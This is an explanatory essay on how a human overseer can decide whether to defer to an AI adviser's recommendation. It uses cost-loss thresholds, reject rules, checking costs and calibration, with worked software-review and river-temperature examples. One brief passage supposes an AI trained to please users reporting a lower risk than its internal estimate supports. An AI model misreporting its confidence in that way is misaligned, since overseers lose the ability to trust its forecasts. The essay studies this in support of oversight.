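# When a human overseer should defer to an AI recommendation: forecast quality, forecast value and the costs of error

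## AI advice as a forecast

An AI system that advises a person on a decision is in much the same position as a weather forecaster. The forecaster estimates the chance of frost, and a fruit grower decides whether to light the orchard heaters. The forecaster knows more about the weather, but the grower knows what a lost crop would cost and bears the consequences. Meteorologists have studied this division of labour for about a century and have worked out how good a forecast must be before a given user should act on it. The same reasoning applies to an AI that reviews software or reads medical scans, as long as a person makes the final decision.

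The overseer is whoever receives the AI's advice and has authority over the final decision. An overseer who takes the action the AI recommends defers to it, and one who takes a different action overrides it. The overseer can also check, which means spending time or money on further evidence before deciding, for example by asking a second engineer to read the code.

An AI's advice can be a forecast or a recommendation. A forecast is the AI's stated probability that an event will happen or that a case is harmful, such as 0.20. A recommendation is an action the AI advises, such as "hold this change". A recommendation is normally based on a forecast, or something equivalent, and a cutoff. The AI advises holding the change if the probability is above the cutoff and releasing it if the probability is below. The cutoff reflects somebody's view of which mistakes are worse, rather than a fact about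 the case, and the overseer often cannot see it.

The cutoff for issuing a warning can affect how many warnings a forecaster gives. *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* (Wilks) gives a hypothetical set of weather forecasts. If the forecaster warns whenever the probability of bad weather reaches 0.3, 45% of the forecasts are warnings. If the forecaster waits for 0.5, only 30% are, even though the forecaster's beliefs about the weather are the same. *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) treats a yes-or-no forecast as a probability forecast that can only be 0 or 1, and calls it "completely confident". An AI that answers only "harmful" or "harmless" therefore uses the same word for a change it thinks is 55% likely to be harmful and one it thinks is 99% likely to be.

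A forecast also needs a clearly defined event. The official "probability of precipitation" in the United States is the probability of at least 0.01 inches at a specific place during the forecast period. Wilks recounts that both the public and some forecasters have misunderstood it, partly because they were unsure whether it referred to a point or a whole area. The word "harmful" is also ambiguous. It might cover a software change that crashes a server within the hour, or one that leaks data a year later, and a 0.20 probability of harm has no clear meaning until someone specifies which of these count.

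The base rate is the fraction of all cases in which the event happens. If 100 of 1,000 changes are harmful, the base rate is 0.10, and an overseer who knows nothing else about a particular change should put its chance of harm at 0.10. The overseer can make this estimate without the AI, so it is the natural baseline for judging the AI's advice.

### Two senses of "defer"

Machine-learning researchers use "defer" in the reverse direction, for an AI deferring to a human, and call the problem "learning to defer". *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem in 2018, and Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri with pioneering the joint training of a predictor and a rule for passing cases on, starting in 2016.

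*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) formally defines a decision rule that takes in the features of a case and returns either a label or a symbol, ⊥, which sends the case to the human. The loss comes from any error in the label if the rule returns one, and from any error in the human's answer if it returns ⊥. The best rule sends the case to the human when the probability that the human will be right is higher than the model's confidence in its most likely label. Building such a system requires evidence about the human's mistakes as well as the model's. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, object that existing methods require large amounts of training data labelled by every expert, and costly retraining when the group of experts changes.

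In learning to defer, a routing policy chooses which cases the human will answer, whereas an overseer already has the AI's advice and must choose what to do with it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* argues that a human can outperform the best possible predictor on the data the model sees only with access to further information. An overseer who wants to improve on the AI's forecast needs an advantage of that kind. But an overseer may have reason to override the AI's recommendation without extra information if their costs of error differ from those behind the recommendation.

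### Consistency, quality and value

In *What is a good forecast?* (1993), Allan Murphy, an American meteorologist who spent much of his career on the evaluation and use of forecasts, distinguished three things people may mean when they call a forecast good. Consistency is how closely the forecast matches the forecaster's judgment. Quality is how closely the forecasts match what then happened. Value is the additional benefit, economic or otherwise, that decision makers get from using the forecasts.

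A forecaster who privately puts the chance of rain at 70% but announces 90% to be safe is inconsistent. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, point out that consistency is the only type of forecast goodness fully under the forecaster's control, and that other people can hardly verify it. They examined 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City but could not draw any conclusion about consistency because they did not know what the forecasters had really thought.

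For an AI adviser, consistency would mean that the probability it reports matches the best estimate its internal workings support. Some AI systems may not have a single such estimate, and an overseer who sees only the output is no better placed than Brooks and Doswell were. Human advisers show how consistency can fail. *What Is a 'Good' Estimate?*, a Communications of the ACM column that applies Murphy's scheme to software projects, describes managers under intense pressure to lower their best estimates to fit commitments already made. Some estimators lower the figure before anybody asks. A developer who trained an AI to produce answers that users like could unintentionally get a similar result.

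Brown quotes Murphy's judgment that leaving the uncertainty out of a forecast is "an extreme form of inconsistency". By this standard, an AI that internally estimates a 0.20 probability of harm but reports only "harmless" is inconsistent even when the change turns out to be harmless.

Forecast quality depends on the forecasts and the outcomes, regardless of who uses the forecasts or why. A forecast verification guide from the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) lists nine aspects of quality. One is calibration, also called reliability, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an AI is well calibrated, about a fifth of the changes to which it gives a 0.20 probability of harm should prove harmful. Another is resolution, the extent to which the AI sorts cases into groups whose observed frequencies differ from the base rate. An AI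 that gave every change the base rate of 0.10 would have perfect calibration but no resolution, so it would not help an overseer judge which changes are more likely to be harmful.

No single score captures all of this. Brooks and Doswell compare a forecaster who makes ten errors of one degree with another who makes nine perfect forecasts and one error of ten degrees. Both have an average error of one degree, but the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, is 1 degree for the first and 3.16 for the second. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, gives a case from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in which a set of forecasts had substantial skill through all ten days of their range by one standard measure, but none after day eight by another. Simple accuracy is particularly easy to misread. If 100 of 1,000 software changes are harmful,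 an AI that labels every one of them harmless is right 90% of the time. CAWCR warns of the same effect with rare weather, where "no event" is the most common category and dominates the percentage.

A forecast's value, unlike its quality, depends on what somebody does with it. Wilks quotes a later statement by Murphy that weather forecasts "possess no intrinsic value in an economic sense" and acquire it by influencing behaviour. More precisely, a set of forecasts can have positive value for a user only if at least some of them lead to a better action than the one the user would have taken without them. Value is therefore always relative to a baseline, often the base rate, and to a particular user with particular options, so two users may get quite different value from identical forecasts.

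A forecast can be high in quality but low in value, or the reverse. CAWCR's example of high quality with little value is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is almost certain to be right but changes nobody's plans. In the reverse case, a computer model correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. The forecast would do badly on most standard scores, yet it could be very useful to a forecaster preparing a public forecast. A less extreme and perhaps more typical case comes from Oklahoma, where the human forecasters' average error was 2.80 degrees Fahrenheit, against 3.04 for a simple average of two computer-based forecasts. The human forecasts were better, but Brooks and Doswell left open how much value the quarter-degree improvement had for anyone.

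A forecast's value can also rise without any gain in skill. Nelson and Winter (1960), in *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, a study for the RAND Corporation, concluded that forecasters could make their forecasts more valuable by communicating them in a different form. According to the software column in Communications of the ACM, a quick, rough estimate may be worth more than a slow, expensive one if the rough estimate leads a firm to cancel a hopeless project and the expensive one only justifies a marginal project.

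An AI's score on a test set measures forecast quality. An overseer needs that score, but it doesn't account for what the overseer would have done without the AI or how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The cost-loss rule

The cost-loss model is the simplest way to account for costs. A user faces one possible adverse event and can either take a precaution or do nothing. If the user does nothing and the event happens, the user loses L. The precaution costs C whether or not the event happens, and it prevents the entire loss.

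| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

Now consider all the occasions on which the probability of the event is p. A user who takes the precaution on these occasions pays C every time. A user who does nothing pays L on a fraction p of them and nothing on the rest, which comes to pL on average. The precaution is the cheaper course when

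C < pL,

or, after dividing both sides by L, when

p > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio. In this model it is also the user's threshold, the probability above which the user should take the precaution. When p equals C/L, taking the precaution and not taking it cost the same on average. When C is greater than L, the precaution is never worth taking, because it costs more than the loss itself.

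The rule's threshold for acting is the cost-loss ratio, which can be far from one half. Richardson collects ratios from studies of actual decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. At a ratio of 0.125, a highway authority should send out the gritting lorries once the chance of ice passes one in eight, although on most such nights there will be no ice. Gritting on those ice-free nights would not be a mistake, because the authority would be paying a small cost repeatedly to avoid a large one.

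The idea is decades older than the official probability forecasts of 1965. Wilks traces similar reasoning to two 1922 papers, one by Ångström on the effectiveness of weather warnings and one by Bilham, both about forecasts without probabilities. Thompson presented the cost-loss problem in its familiar form in 1950, as a consequence of "the principle of calculated risk". In the same year Gringorten derived an equivalent model to show why forecasting and decision making should be separate jobs, and how probabilities make this possible. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits Thompson and Brier (1955) with showing that comparing p with C/L gives the best results over a long run of repeated decisions. In 1962 Edward Epstein introduced meteorology to the wider framework of Bayesian decision analysis, which allows any number of actions and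 events. His doctoral student Murphy developed the work over the following decades.

Gringorten's separation of jobs also applies to an AI and its overseer. The forecaster supplies p without needing to know anybody's costs, and the user supplies C/L without needing to know any meteorology. A yes-or-no forecast prevents this separation because the forecaster has to pick a cutoff for every user. Carter noted that forecasters who announced only the likelier outcome were in effect assuming an "average" user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5. None of the ratios in Richardson's list is close to that. Wilks wrote that such a forecaster is "usurping the role of the decision makers" without knowing their economic situation. An AI that gives recommendations without probabilities does the same to its overseer, unless somebody has set its cutoff to suit that overseer's costs.

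The rule makes the strong assumptions that the precaution works completely, that the user can put C and L on one scale, and that the user cares only about average expense over many decisions. Carter considers an operator with little capital who, to avoid an unlucky run of losses, would take precautions more often than the rule prescribes.

To apply the rule, the user also needs a probability they have reason to believe. In 1966, when the US Weather Bureau's probabilities were new, Epstein gave them about as much weight as ten past observations. With that weight, a stated probability of 0.5 was compatible with a true probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. By 1980, half a year of national forecasts supplied some 12,000 cases for testing the probabilities, and Wilks concludes that users can accept such probabilities as stated where the record supports them. An overseer with a newly installed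 AI has little record to check, and so is closer to Epstein's position in 1966.

### One AI and two overseers

Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 software changes before deployment and gives the probability that each is harmful. Of these, 100 are harmful, so the base rate is 0.10. The AI uses only four probabilities, and among the changes given each probability, the harmful share equals that probability.

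| AI's forecast | Number of changes | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 150 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 50 | 30 |
| All changes | 1,000 | 100 |

No real system matches this exactly. Because the match is exact here, neither overseer has any reason to distrust the numbers for now.

Two overseers receive these forecasts. One is responsible for software that runs in a hospital, and the other for a test site, where a failure is little more than a nuisance. Each can hold a change or release it. Holding a change costs 1 unit at either place, say for the delay and staff time, and prevents all loss. Releasing a harmful change causes a loss of 20 units at the hospital and 2 at the test site. The cost-loss ratio is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, for the hospital and 1/2, or 0.5, for the test site.

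Without the AI, both overseers would have to decide from the base rate alone. It is above the hospital's threshold of 0.05 and below the test site's threshold of 0.5, so the hospital's overseer would hold all 1,000 changes and the test site's overseer would release them all. With the forecasts, the hospital's overseer can release the 500 changes at 0.02, and the test site's overseer should hold the 50 at 0.60.

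The two overseers still differ on the 450 changes at 0.10 and 0.20, which the hospital's overseer holds and the test site's overseer releases. If the AI recommended releasing a change at 0.20, the hospital's overseer would have to override it and the test site's overseer would defer. Both would be right, even though they believe the same forecast and know the same things about the change.

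## Setting the threshold from the costs

The hospital's threshold of 0.05 came from the cost-loss rule, which assumes that holding a change costs the same whether or not the change is harmful, and that holding a harmful change prevents the entire loss. Many precautions meet neither assumption. For example, holding back a security fix leaves a known weakness open, and holding a faulty change may prevent only part of the damage. In such cases, the overseer needs a separate cost for each combination of action and outcome.

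### The general threshold

Richardson labels the four costs C₁₁ to C₂₂. For the software changes they are:

| | Change is harmful | Change is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | C₁₁ | C₁₂ |
| Release | C₂₁ | C₂₂ |

If the probability of harm is p, holding costs pC₁₁ + (1 − p)C₁₂ on average and releasing costs pC₂₁ + (1 − p)C₂₂. Holding is cheaper when

(1 − p)(C₁₂ − C₂₂) < p(C₂₁ − C₁₁).

The left side is the expected cost of holding a change that turns out to be harmless. The right side is the expected loss that holding avoids. The two are equal at the threshold

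p* = (C₁₂ − C₂₂) / [(C₁₂ − C₂₂) + (C₂₁ − C₁₁)],

and the overseer should hold any change with a higher probability of harm.

The threshold depends only on the differences within each column. C₁₂ − C₂₂ is the cost of a needless hold, compared with releasing the same harmless change. C₂₁ − C₁₁ is the cost of a wrongful release, compared with holding the same harmful change. At the hospital these differences are 1 and 20 − 1 = 19, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05, as before. It is easy to enter the full loss of 20 for a wrongful release by mistake, forgetting that holding the change would have cost 1 anyway. This mistake barely changes the hospital's threshold, but it would lower the test site's from 1/2 to 1/3.

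Suppose that holding prevents only half the loss, perhaps because engineers find the fault in only half of the harmful changes they hold. Holding a harmful change then costs the hospital 1 + 10 = 11 units, 9 fewer than releasing it. The threshold becomes 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10, twice what it was. The hospital should still hold the 200 changes at 0.20 and 0.60, but for the 300 at 0.10, holding and releasing now cost the same on average. At the test site, holding a harmful change would cost 1 + 1 = 2 units, the same as releasing it. The threshold there rises to 1, and holding never has a lower average cost than releasing.

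Costly delays also raise the threshold. If holding a harmless urgent fix costs the hospital 3 units instead of 1, the threshold is 3/(3 + 19), or about 0.14. At a probability of 0.10, the overseer should therefore release an urgent fix but hold a routine change.

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews its use for tuberculosis, where the two errors are treating a healthy patient and leaving a sick one untreated.

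### Forecast and recommendation

Suppose the AI also gives recommendations, and advises "hold" only when the probability of harm is above 0.5. The test site uses the same threshold, so its overseer can defer every time. The hospital's overseer should override the 450 "release" recommendations where the probability of harm is 0.10 or 0.20, even if they trust all of the AI's probabilities.

Always deferring to the AI would cost the hospital 1,450 units, made up of 50 for holding 50 changes and 1,400 for releasing 70 harmful ones at 20 units each. Holding everything, which requires no AI, would cost 1,000. Applying the hospital's own threshold to the forecasts would cost 700, made up of 500 for holding 500 changes and 200 for releasing 10 harmful ones.

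The hospital needs the probabilities to make this saving. If the overseer saw only the words "hold" and "release", the 950 changes marked "release" would be indistinguishable, and 70 of them are harmful. That 7.4% harm rate is still above the hospital's threshold, so the overseer's best policy would be to hold them all, at a cost of 1,000.

Software companies have used hold-everything policies. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup and Silyutin, 2026) describes freezes that block every change regardless of risk and create a lot of extra work for developers. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) reports that one large technology company used to freeze its code during major revenue events such as the holiday season, but has since moved to managing changes according to their risk.

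Forecasts of this kind are useful but far from perfect. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained models at Meta to predict which changes would cause severe faults. Blocking the riskiest 5% of changes with their baseline model would have caught 18.7% of the severe faults, and blocking the riskiest 50% would have caught 84.6%. The imaginary AI is a little better, since the 5% of changes it rates riskiest contain 30% of the harmful ones, and the riskiest 50% contain 90%.

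A later Meta system, described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), keeps the forecast separate from the cutoff. A model gives every code change a risk score, and each organisation within the company sets its own threshold for releasing changes without human review. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. Changes from some trusted automated sources qualify if they are in the safest 50%.

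However, these thresholds are ranks, and the cost-loss rule requires probabilities. An overseer who knows that a change is among the safest 50% still doesn't know whether its chance of causing an incident is one in a hundred or one in a million. Changes that went through the system caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But the system selects low-risk changes and leaves the riskier ones to people, so the incident rate for its changes should be lower even if its reviews add nothing. Adams and colleagues say the comparison is not a causal estimate.

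### Checking before deciding

Overseers can often gather more information before they choose. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, analysed this option for doctors, who can order a test before deciding on treatment. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between.

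For the software changes, suppose that a check costs k and always reveals whether a change is harmful. The overseer then holds the harmful changes, at a cost of C each, and releases the rest, so checking costs k + pC on average. Releasing without a check costs pL. Checking is therefore cheaper than releasing when

p > k/(L − C).

Holding without a check costs C, so checking is cheaper than holding when

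p < 1 − k/C.

If a check costs 0.5 units, the hospital's thresholds are 0.5/19, or about 0.026, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The average cost of each action, per change, is:

| AI's forecast | Release | Hold | Check | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.52 | Release |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Check |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | Check |
| 0.60 | 12.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | Hold |

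The hospital should check the 450 changes at 0.10 and 0.20. The checks cost 225 units, and holding the 60 harmful changes they reveal costs another 60. The harmful changes released at 0.02 add 200 units and the changes held at 0.60 add 50, for a total of 535, down from 700.

Being able to check changes also makes the AI's forecasts less valuable to the hospital. Without forecasts, the overseer would have only the base rate of 0.10. Because that rate lies between the two thresholds, the overseer should check every change, which would cost 600 units. The forecasts therefore save the hospital only 65 units when it can check, compared with 300 when it cannot.

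At the test site, the lower threshold is 0.5/(2 − 1) and the upper is 1 − 0.5. Both equal 0.5, so a check that costs 0.5 units saves no money at any probability. A perfect check can save money only if it costs less than C(1 − C/L), which is 0.95 units at the hospital and 0.5 at the test site. If a check cost 0.3 units, the test site should check the 50 changes at 0.60, though this would save only 5 units in total.

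Reviewers may not have time for every worthwhile check. If the hospital could make only 300, it should use them on the changes at 0.10, although those at 0.20 are riskier. Without a check, it would hold both groups, so a check saves money only when it finds a harmless change that can be released. Changes at 0.10 are more often harmless, so checking them saves 0.40 units per check, compared with 0.30 at 0.20. Where unchecked changes are released, as in Meta's automated system, reviewers should check the riskiest changes first.

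Checks also make mistakes. A check's sensitivity, Se, is the share of harmful changes it recognises, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless changes it clears. De Rooij and colleagues give the two thresholds for a test that is imperfect but free. With a cost k added, checking pays when p is above

[k + (1 − Sp)C] / [(1 − Sp)C + Se(L − C)]

and below

[Sp·C − k] / [Sp·C + (1 − Se)(L − C)].

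If the hospital's second engineer correctly identifies 90% of harmful changes and 90% of harmless ones, these thresholds are 0.035 and 0.14. The overseer should then check only the changes with a 0.10 probability of harm and hold those at 0.20 without a check. The total cost is 664, so checking saves 36 units instead of 165.

Many checks produce a graded result, such as a reviewer's level of concern, which someone then has to turn into a yes or no by choosing a cutoff. The best cutoff depends on how likely harm was before the check. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that threshold models recommend too little testing when they ignore this and treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed.

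### Chow's rule and fallible reviewers

In pattern recognition, a classifier, such as a program that reads printed characters, can "reject" a case, which means declining to answer so that a person or a further test can settle it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for rejecting cases. In the simple form given by *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), every error costs 1 and every rejection costs c. If the classifier's most likely answer has probability q, giving that answer costs 1 − q on average, so the classifier should reject the case when q is no higher than 1 − c. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states the rule for any set of costs. The classifier should find the answer with the lowest expected loss and reject the case if that loss is greater than the cost of rejecting.

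The test site fits the simple form of Chow's rule because a needless hold and a wrongful release each cost 1 unit more than the right decision. The hospital doesn't, because a wrongful release there costs 19 times as much as a needless hold. If a perfect check costs 0.5 units, the hospital's overseer should be more than 97% confident that release is right before releasing a change unchecked, but needs only 50% confidence that a hold is right to hold one unchecked.

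Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, extended the rule to unequal costs by using two thresholds and rejecting the cases that fall between them. He tested it on a neural network that diagnosed diabetes, using seven combinations of costs and rewards. In four of them rejection was never worthwhile, because the rewards for correct answers were large compared with the penalties for errors, and a rejected case earned no reward. In the other three, rejection improved the results. With the heaviest penalties, the network rejected 70% of the patients with diabetes and 57% of those without. These percentages are rough because the test set had only about 77 cases.

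Tortorella set his thresholds from the network's measured error rates instead of assuming its scores were accurate. This matters because Chow's rule assumes exact probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the probabilities are inexact, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. An overseer who applies the rule to an AI's stated confidence therefore also needs evidence that the confidence is calibrated.

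Chow's rule puts a single price on rejection and does not ask how good the next decision maker is. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider an overseer who can accept the AI's answer or work out the case alone. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake costs β, and solving the case costs λ in effort. The overseer solves cases correctly with probability a. Accepting is the better choice when the AI's confidence is at least

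a − λ/(1 + β).

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, an infallible overseer should accept the AI's answer at 75% confidence or more. One who is right 80% of the time should accept it at 55% or more. Raising β, the cost of a mistake, to 5 moves the infallible overseer's threshold to about 92%. The formula gives both kinds of mistake the same cost and assumes that the overseer is equally accurate on every case, which is unlikely if cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for people.

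The rule also implies that the AI's accuracy matters only in cases where the overseer would accept its answer. Bansal and colleagues tried training models to do better on those cases, even if they did worse on the others. This usually raised the expected payoff calculated from the models' own probabilities, but the payoff from actual outcomes fell on all four real datasets.

### The Columbia River study

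*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) combines errors of unequal weight, a penalty for each review and a fallible reviewer in one test. The test uses data from the Columbia River at The Dalles, in the north-western United States, where water above 18°C can harm migrating salmon. A classifier uses weather and river-flow data to estimate the probability that the water is above 18°C on a given day, and predicts a "stress day" if the probability is above one half. The researchers trained it on data from before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, all between August and November. It was right on 92.7% of them.

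The study charges 100 units for missing a stress day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. A policy decides each day whether to act on the classifier's prediction or send the day to the expert, which the researchers call "deferring" in the machine-learning sense. If r is the probability that the prediction is wrong, p the probability of a stress day and a the expert's accuracy, the policy sends the day for review when

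r × (cost of that error) > 1 + (1 − a)[100p + 3(1 − p)].

The left side is the expected cost of acting on the prediction. The right side is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the expert's own mistakes. A perfect expert makes no mistakes, so the right side is just the cost of the review, which is 1. A wrongful release costs 100, so a prediction of "safe" needs review if its chance of being wrong is above 1/100, or 0.01. A needless hold costs 3, so a prediction of "stress" needs review if its chance of being wrong is above 1/3, or 0.333. These are the same thresholds as for a perfect check.

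The researchers compared two ways of estimating r. One was Chow's rule, applied to the classifier's own confidence. The other was a separate model that drew on six groups of signals, including the classifier's confidence, disagreement among its component models and how unusual the day's conditions were. The separate model was slightly better at ranking predictions by their risk of error. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong prediction as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one, was 0.889, against 0.869 for confidence alone. Yet its decisions cost more:

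| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, cutoff at one half | None | about 2.6 |
| Classifier alone, cutoff adjusted to the costs | None | 0.596 |
| Six-signal risk model | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Chow's rule | 31.0% | 0.416 |

(The first cost is worked out from the 78.4% saving that Yu and colleagues report for the six-signal model.)

A good ranking puts the riskier predictions first but does not show where on the list the risk of error falls to 0.01. To find that point, the six-signal model had to estimate very small risks from 1,195 past predictions, of which about 8% were wrong. It sent many more days for review than Chow's rule did, and its remaining errors still cost slightly more.

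The biggest saving in the table came from moving the classifier's cutoff, which required no expert. Adding an expert who was always right, and using the better of the two review policies, saved a further 0.18 units a day. An overseer whose AI uses a cutoff of one half should therefore correct the cutoff before adding a more elaborate system of review.

The researchers also simulated experts who make mistakes. Review improves accuracy only if the expert is more accurate than the classifier on the days sent for review. On the days chosen by the six-signal model, the expert had to be right more than 93.05% of the time. In the simulations, review lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3% when the expert was right 90% of the time, and raised it to 93.6% when the expert was right 95% of the time.

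However, break-even accuracy is a poor guide to cost. With an expert who was right only 70% of the time, and a policy that allowed for that error rate, overall accuracy fell to 84.2%. The cost was 1.563 a day, well below the unadjusted classifier's 2.6, because avoiding one miss saves more than many false alarms add. This was still far above the 0.596 that the adjusted cutoff achieved with no expert.

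Neither way of estimating risk was better in general. The researchers repeated the comparison with 12 other classifiers, and the six-signal model had a lower cost than Chow's rule for six of them. With a classifier they had deliberately made overconfident, it cut the cost from 1.478 to 0.566. A simpler model that only corrected the classifier's confidence, separately for "safe" and "stress" predictions, did about as well on average as the six-signal model.

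The researchers then applied the Columbia classifier to ten other river stations without retraining it, and it was wrong on 33.6% to 82.8% of days, depending on the station. Chow's rule, which relies on the classifier's confidence, sent at most 35.6% of days to the expert at any station and never had the lowest cost. The six-signal policy included a safeguard that raised the estimated risk when conditions differed too much from the training data. The safeguard flagged every day at every station, so the expert reviewed every prediction, at a cost of 1 unit a day. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only with a perfect expert who had time to review every day's prediction. Although the safeguard had detected the changed conditions, the six-signal model was almost no better than Chow's rule at choosing which days to review when the researchers limited reviews to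 a fixed share of days.

The experts were simulated and the costs were illustrative, so the study doesn't establish what review is worth on a real river. The prediction task was also fairly easy. A model that used only the month was right 94.1% of the time, more often than the classifier.

### When nobody has priced the harms

Few overseers have a price list like the one in the Columbia River study, but they don't need one to find the threshold, which depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other.

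One way to set the threshold is to ask the overseer to choose between hypothetical options. Richardson describes offering a user either a certain outcome or a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. A questioner could ask the hospital's overseer to choose between holding a change and releasing it with a stated probability of harm, then vary the probability until the overseer has no preference. That probability is the threshold. It also reflects the overseer's attitude to risk, so someone who particularly dreads a large loss will give a lower figure than one calculated from average costs.

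People's answers to such questions can differ greatly from what their own values imply. De Rooij and colleagues found that most physicians say they would not treat tuberculosis below a probability of 20–50%, while the threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and its treatment is around 2–3%. In one study, 28 health workers in Rwanda gave an average threshold of 52.5%, but their own estimates of the harms implied a threshold of 2.8%, or 11.9% with cost and regret included.

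One explanation is that the physicians felt worse about harm caused by unnecessary treatment than about harm from a disease they left untreated. Whether that feeling should count is a question of values that cannot be settled with the formula. An overseer who expects a penalty for overriding the AI may similarly give a threshold that reflects the penalty more than the harm. When the stated and calculated thresholds are far apart, the overseer should find out which harms account for the gap before using either.

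A group can also derive the threshold from a list of harms. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) asked postgraduate health students to list every harm of acting needlessly and every harm of wrongly failing to act. After discussing the list, each student divided 100 points among the harms. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of needless action. If the hospital's staff gave 5 points to the harms of needless holds and 95 to the harms of wrongful releases, the threshold would be 0.05, the same as the formula gives for costs of 1 and 19.

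The thresholds were only moderately stable. Four groups considering treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis set thresholds between 50% and 53%, one of them after a second round of weighing. Two groups considering a change of HIV treatment set theirs at 24% and 42%. The method also affected the threshold, which was about 36% for drug-resistant tuberculosis when students made decisions based on descriptions of individual patients instead of weighing harms.

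The right threshold can also vary from case to case. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians made decisions about hypothetical HIV patients who might have tuberculosis. Their decisions implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% for a hospital patient in stable condition and 3.4% for an unstable one, for whom a delay would be more dangerous. Someone overseeing a hospital's software might likewise need one threshold for the pharmacy system and another for the staff canteen menu.

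### Testing a range of costs

These methods give a range more often than a single figure, so the overseer needs to know whether the decision would be the same across the whole range. The same applies to choosing an AI. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that ranking AIs by accuracy amounts to assuming that both kinds of error cost the same. They propose that users choose the lowest and highest plausible thresholds and compare the AIs' average performance between them.

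One test of this approach compared four models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a certain risk of cancer, but they disagree on whether that risk should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One of the models had been adjusted to perform well around 2%. It was clearly the worst when averaged over all possible thresholds, from 0 to 1, but the best between 1.66% and 3%, where its average cost of error was about 18% lower than the others'. Moderate changes to the ends of that range did not alter the ranking.

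For an individual decision, the overseer can work out how much the costs would have to change before a different action became best. If holding costs 1 unit and there is no option to check, all the hospital's decisions stay the same for any loss between 10 and 50 units, because the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.10. The estimated loss of 20 units could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction without changing any of the hospital's decisions. The test site's decisions stay the same for any loss between about 1.7 and 5 units.

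Suppose the hospital knows only that the loss is between 8 and 40 units. The threshold could then be anywhere from 0.025 to 0.125, so the overseer is in doubt only about the 300 changes at 0.10. Holding them all would cost 60 units more than releasing them if the loss were 8, but would save 900 units if it were 40. Holding is the safer choice unless the overseer has good reason to believe the lower figure.

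A perfect check at 0.5 units would be better still. Each change at 0.10 would cost 0.60 units in total whatever the loss is, because no harmful change would get through. That is less than holding or releasing would cost anywhere in the range. The uncertain decision would then be whether to check the 500 changes at 0.02, which is worthwhile only if the loss is above 26 units.

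## Testing and correcting the AI's probabilities

So far, both overseers have accepted the AI's probabilities without testing them. That was safe only because the share of harmful changes in each group matched the forecast exactly. A real overseer has to compare the AI's past forecasts with what happened, and can often correct the probabilities if they are wrong.

### Drawing a reliability diagram

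The overseer first collects past cases in which the AI made its forecast before the outcome was known. "Harmful" must mean the same thing in every case. The overseer then groups cases with the same or similar forecasts into bins and works out the share of harmful cases in each. A reliability diagram plots this share against the forecast. If the AI is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. As CAWCR explains, points below the diagonal mean that the probabilities are too high, and points above it mean that they are too low.

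Suppose a new version of the AI sorts the 1,000 software changes into the same four groups as before but gives the groups different probabilities:

| Old forecast | New forecast | Number of changes | Harmful changes | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 500 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 300 | 30 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 150 | 30 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |

The new AI understates the risk of the 950 safer changes and overstates the risk of the other 50.

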